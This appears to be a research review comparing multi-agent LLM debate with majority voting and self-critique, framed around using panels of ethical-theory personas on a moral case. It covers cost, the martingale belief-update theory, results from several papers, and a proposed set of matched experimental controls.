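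Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, measured token use and running time on 23 small open-weight models. Three agents debating for three rounds used 3.4 times as many tokens as nine independent answers and took 1.6 times as long, although both methods generated almost the same amount of text. The formula gives a token ratio of 4 ignoring the prompt, and 3.4 if the prompt is a quarter as long as an answer.

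Long transcripts can also make a debate fail without anyone noticing. A model can only handle a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. In some of Ferreira and colleagues' debates, the transcript filled the window and the agents returned empty answers, which the scoring program counted as wrong. One model scored 24% on a set of hard science questions with a 16,000-token window and 82% with a 131,000-token one.

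A person who supervises the panel also has to read the debate. At about three quarters of a word per token and 240 words a minute, 9,000 tokens take 28 minutes to read, compared with a minute and a half for a single answer. Reading only the six final answers would take about nine minutes, but the reader would miss any objections the agents had dropped earlier. Twenty repeated debates, enough to show whether a panel's verdict is stable, would take more than nine hours to read.

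### Why voting may account for most of the gain

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, a paper from the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, asked how much of debate's advantage over a single answer comes from discussion and how much from having several answers to vote on. Their main tests used five copies of a small model on seven sets of questions. These are the average percentages of correct answers, with the best of nine debate versions for each model:

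| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1 | 62.0 |
| Best debate version | 73.8 | 69.9 |
| Vote without debate | 76.9 | 72.4 |

With Qwen, voting's lead over debate comes entirely from the arithmetic set, where voting was right 99% of the time and debate 76%. On the other six sets, debate averaged 73.4% and voting 73.2%. With Llama, voting still led by about two points when arithmetic was excluded.

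Only one of the seven sets is about values. In it, the models choose which of two chatbot replies is more helpful and less harmful. Debate beat voting by up to two points for Qwen and four for Llama on this set, but most scores were close to the 50% expected from guessing. When Choi and colleagues repeated the test with three GPT-4 agents, voting scored slightly higher than debate.

Whether debate or voting does better can also depend on how answers are extracted. On school mathematics problems, debate beat voting by 75.3% to 67.0% when Choi and colleagues used the extraction method from Du and colleagues' original debate study. When they told agents to state the final answer in a fixed format, voting won by 94.0% to 88.7%.

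Choi and colleagues explain the strength of voting with a mathematical model of how agents update their beliefs. Each agent gives every possible answer a weight, and its belief in an answer is that answer's share of the total weight. The agent picks each answer with probability equal to its belief in it. After each round, it adds one unit of weight to an answer for every agent that gave that answer, including itself.

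Suppose five identical agents each start with 6 units of weight on the right answer and 4 on a wrong one, so their belief in the right answer is 0.6. On average, three of the five will give the right answer. Each agent then has 9 units out of 15 on the right answer, and its belief is still 0.6. If four agents happen to be right, the belief rises to 10/15, or 0.67, and if only two are right, it falls to 8/15, or 0.53. In general, for n agents with belief p and total weight W,

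expected new belief = (pW + pn) / (W + n) = p

Mathematicians call a quantity like this a martingale, meaning that its expected next value always equals its present value, like a gambler's money in a fair game. Discussion can bring the agents into agreement, but on average it does not move them towards the right answer.

Voting improves on the individual agents because it strengthens a slight tendency to be right. If five agents each have an independent 60% chance of being right, their majority is right 68.3% of the time. If they exchange answers once before answering again, the majority is right only 67.5% of the time, because an unlucky first round makes all five more likely to answer wrongly in the second.

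Choi and colleagues report that their agents' average accuracy stayed essentially flat over the rounds, as expected for a martingale. That is roughly true for medicine and common sense, but on formal logic Qwen's accuracy fell from 49% to 40% over five rounds. The record also seems to begin after the agents first exchanged answers. A single Qwen agent got 81% of the sums right, but the average agent in the first recorded round got only 54%. If those agents had already read one another's answers, the exchange made them much less accurate, which the theory does not predict.

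### Which assumptions fail on a moral panel

The theorem holds if all the agents start with the same beliefs and see one another's answers. On a panel of ethical theories, the agents are deliberately given different starting beliefs. In Maria's case, suppose the utilitarian, the deontologist and the virtue ethicist each have a belief of 0.8 in "tell her", the care ethicist has 0.2, and each agent has a total weight of 10. After one round, the expected belief is 0.76 for each of the first three and 0.33 for the care ethicist, but the panel's expected average is still 0.65. Choi and colleagues prove that this average is a martingale too, provided that every agent has the same total weight and sees all the others' answers.

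Real agents differ in how readily they change their views. If the care ethicist had a total weight of only 5, it would move to 0.40, and the panel's average would rise to 0.67. Discussion would then favour the views of the agents that change least, even though a designer has no reason to expect those agents to be the wisest. Discussion had the same effect when GPT-4.1 debated more flexible models about Reddit posts.

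The calculation does not depend on which answer is correct, so researchers can test the theory on moral questions without an answer key, by checking whether average support for a verdict drifts during discussion. Keshmirian and colleagues found such a drift in pairs of deontological agents. Whatever caused it, the theory predicts no average drift among agents that only count each other's answers.

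The theory also assumes a fixed list of answers, but a moral discussion can produce a new option, such as giving Jo's husband a week to confess. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) notes that the martingale result need not apply to open-ended tasks where a judge scores the quality of each response. Choi and colleagues suggest grouping similar responses and counting the groups. That would work for different wordings of "tell her", but an option nobody has thought of yet has no starting weight.

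For ethics, the most important assumption in Choi and colleagues' basic model is that agents respond only to the number of agents behind each answer. Suppose the case includes the detail that Jo once said she would rather not know about an affair, and only the care ethicist notices. Pointing this out could reasonably change three other verdicts. In the model, the message would add one unit of weight to the care ethicist's answer, the same as a message with no argument.

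Two later papers relax this assumption. In *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026), agents also evaluate the arguments they read, and their belief in the right answer rises on average if those evaluations favour it. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) gets a similar result when agents state their confidence and that confidence correlates with correctness. It also shows that more varied first answers improve a group's starting chances of success without changing the martingale. This suggests that much of the benefit of including a care ethicist could be had by collecting its first answer, without any discussion.

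Agents that consider each other's arguments can improve their answers, but they don't always. In Hao and colleagues' experiment, the answer changes that depended on a peer's reasoning introduced slightly more mistakes than they corrected. Defenders of moral debate would have to show that agents recognise good moral reasons more reliably than that.

Choi and colleagues also gave the agents professional roles. On medical questions, a panel with a doctor, a psychologist, a mathematician and a programmer scored 84.2% after debate and 82.4% in a vote without one. This would fit the idea that different perspectives help, but the gap is only five questions out of 272. On school mathematics, a panel of five roles did much better by voting, with 93.7% compared with 89.0% for the best debate version.

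### Results at equal computation

The vote in *Debate or Vote* used far fewer calls than the debates. Ferreira and colleagues instead matched the number of answers, comparing three agents over three rounds with a majority vote among nine independent answers. These are averages over their 23 models:

| Questions | One answer | Debate | Vote among nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
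| Academic knowledge | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| Common sense | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

Debate beat a single answer on all three sets but never clearly beat voting. Mixing different models did not change this. Eighty mixed teams scored about one percentage point lower when they debated than when the same models voted. Nearly all the benefit of debate came from the first exchange, so later rounds mostly added computation.

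Personas lowered accuracy when Ferreira and colleagues gave agents unusual styles of reasoning, including a Zen master who speaks in riddles. They searched for the most and least similar trios of personas. Trios of near-identical personas lost between four and seven points on these questions, while the most varied trios generally lost less. The loss was smaller in more capable models. This result is a reason to test personas against plain agents before assuming they help, although an ethical framework may be more useful on a moral question than a Zen master is on a mathematics problem.

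*Think More or Read More?* (Nguyen, Gupta and Le, 2026) compared debate and voting when reading and writing share one limited context window. Voting matched or beat debate in 93% of 980 combinations of model, task, window and group size. With a 1,200-token window, voting led by 42 points because agents that had read their peers' messages had too little room left to reason. With 6,000 tokens, the lead fell below one point. Most moral debates fit comfortably into the windows of current models, so the study offers little evidence against them beyond showing that the extra reading brought no reliable gain. The paper also cites a 2026 study by Wunderlich and colleagues in which debate beat voting when each agent had its own window.

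### Choosing the best of five drafts

A system can also generate several answers and have a model pick the best one. *DeliberationBench* (Kaushal and Singh, January 2026) tested this on 270 questions about facts, reasoning and specialist subjects. Five small models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, each wrote a draft. In the baseline, GPT-4o compared the drafts and chose one. In the debate version, each draft had a defender, and GPT-4o chose after opening statements, rebuttals and closing arguments. There were also two simpler versions, one that ranked the drafts anonymously and one that scored them against a list of criteria.

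The baseline won 82.5% of comparisons over three runs, and debate, the best of the other three methods, won 13.8%. Debate did no better on hard questions than on easy ones. Kaushal and Singh say deliberation takes 1.5 to 2.5 times as much computation as the baseline. Debate was near the top of that range, using 15,884 tokens per question compared with the baseline's 6,400, but the scoring version used only 1.3 times as many as the baseline, and anonymous ranking used about the same number.

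The baseline also drew on five models' drafts, so this result compares ways of choosing among drafts, not a single model with a group. The comparison favours the baseline because GPT-4o picked the baseline's answer and then judged it against the alternatives. A judge with stable preferences will tend to approve its own earlier choice even if another draft is more accurate. Claude 3.5 Haiku, as a second judge, agreed with GPT-4o's rulings only 68% of the time. Every question had a reference answer, so scoring the chosen drafts for accuracy would have been a better test.

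The questions were not specifically moral. If GPT-4o chose the best of five answers to Maria's question, its own moral leanings would determine the choice. The procedure would be cheap to run, but having five answers would misleadingly suggest a collective judgment.

### What current models change during a debate

Most of these comparisons used small or old models. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, September 2026) studied debates among newer ones: three versions of GPT-5.6, Qwen3.8-27B and Thinking Machines' Inkling. Two or three agents discussed 50 opinion questions from international surveys. A few questions were moral, such as whether suicide can be justified, but most were about politics and society. Before each reply, Qian told the agent to seek common ground or to challenge the other's position, or gave no instruction about tone.

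The agents said they strongly agreed with 71% to 96% of messages when told to seek common ground, but only 10% to 19% when told to challenge them. Yet their final answer to a survey question matched their first in 92% to 97% of cases, depending on the group. Groups of different models changed their answers about as rarely as groups of copies of the same model.

Part of this stability probably comes from questions on which the agents agreed from the start. For example, before exchanging any messages, GPT-5.6 Terra and Inkling both completely disagreed that university matters more for boys than for girls, so neither had much reason to switch.

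Qian therefore ran a further test in which one agent had secret instructions to oppose the message it was answering. The agent it opposed changed its answer in 7.7% of these cases, compared with 6.4% in the ordinary debates. The opposition lowered Qwen's endorsement of the paragraph of reasoning it had written earlier from 6.76 to 5.54 on a seven-point scale, while Inkling's hardly changed.

Qian did not test whether the debates improved the answers, and none of the agents represented an ethical theory. But if a moral panel behaved in the same way, a vote after the first round would nearly always match the final verdict. In the example with six agents and three rounds, everything after that vote (12 of the 18 calls and all 54,000 reread tokens) would mainly produce revised reasons. Those can be worth having if a committee wants to see how each view can be defended against criticism, but not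 if it only wants the verdict.

Qian suggests giving agents different information instead of relying on differences between models. A panel could do this with stakeholder personas. The agent for Jo's husband might know that he plans to confess on Sunday, which the other agents could learn only from that agent. In a vote without discussion, they would never learn it. But a designer who has all the facts can put them into one prompt, so debate has an advantage here only if no one has all the facts, for instance because the people involved will not share their full files.

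### Controls for a moral test

A fair test would give every alternative about as much computation as the debate. For the panel of six, this could look as follows:

| Condition | Calls | Tokens written | Earlier answers reread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six personas debate for three rounds | 18 | 9,000 | 54,000 |
| Six personas answer three times each without discussion, then vote | 18 | 9,000 | 0 |
| One model with no persona answers 18 times, then a majority vote | 18 | 9,000 | 0 |
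| One prompt lists all the frameworks, 18 answers, then a majority vote | 18 | 9,000 | 0 |
| Six personas each criticise and revise their own answer twice, then vote | 18 | 9,000 | 9,000 |

If the debate does better than the same personas voting without discussion, the exchange has probably helped. If their vote does better than 18 plain answers, the personas have helped. The prompt that lists all the frameworks tests whether the frameworks need separate agents. Self-critique tests whether agents improve because they read other views or because they get a second and third attempt.

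Self-critique is a serious alternative to debate. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) reports that on difficult academic questions, a Qwen model scored 60.7% after debate and 66.7% when agents corrected their own answers without seeing anyone else's, which took about a third of the tokens. A single agent told to work carefully, try several approaches and check the result also scored 66.7%, using 619 tokens instead of 17,401. It was allowed to write ten times as much as usual but stopped well short of that. Because allowing a longer answer is not enough to match a debate's computation, the single prompt is repeated 18 times in the table.

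Debate costs more than simple voting even when both produce the same number of answers. At a price ratio of five to one, and ignoring the repeated prompts, the money spent on the debate would buy about 40 independent answers instead of 18. Researchers could report one comparison at equal cost, which will matter to a hospital, and another at equal numbers of answers, for theorists interested in what discussion adds.

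The controls also need to produce the same kind of output. A vote returns a verdict and 18 separate explanations, while a debate may end with reasons that respond to one another. A final call that summarises the material in every condition would remove this difference. People who don't know which condition produced a summary could then judge whether it covers the important considerations and whether its recommendation follows from them. Researchers could also score the verdicts on cases with an accepted answer. If debate and voting differ in correctness on one case in ten, and debate's true advantage is three points, an 80% chance of detecting that advantage requires roughly 860 such cases.

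Every condition should also include the full case, keep the wording as similar as possible, and use a temperature above zero. A vote on the first-round answers of the synchronous debate adds another control without extra model calls.
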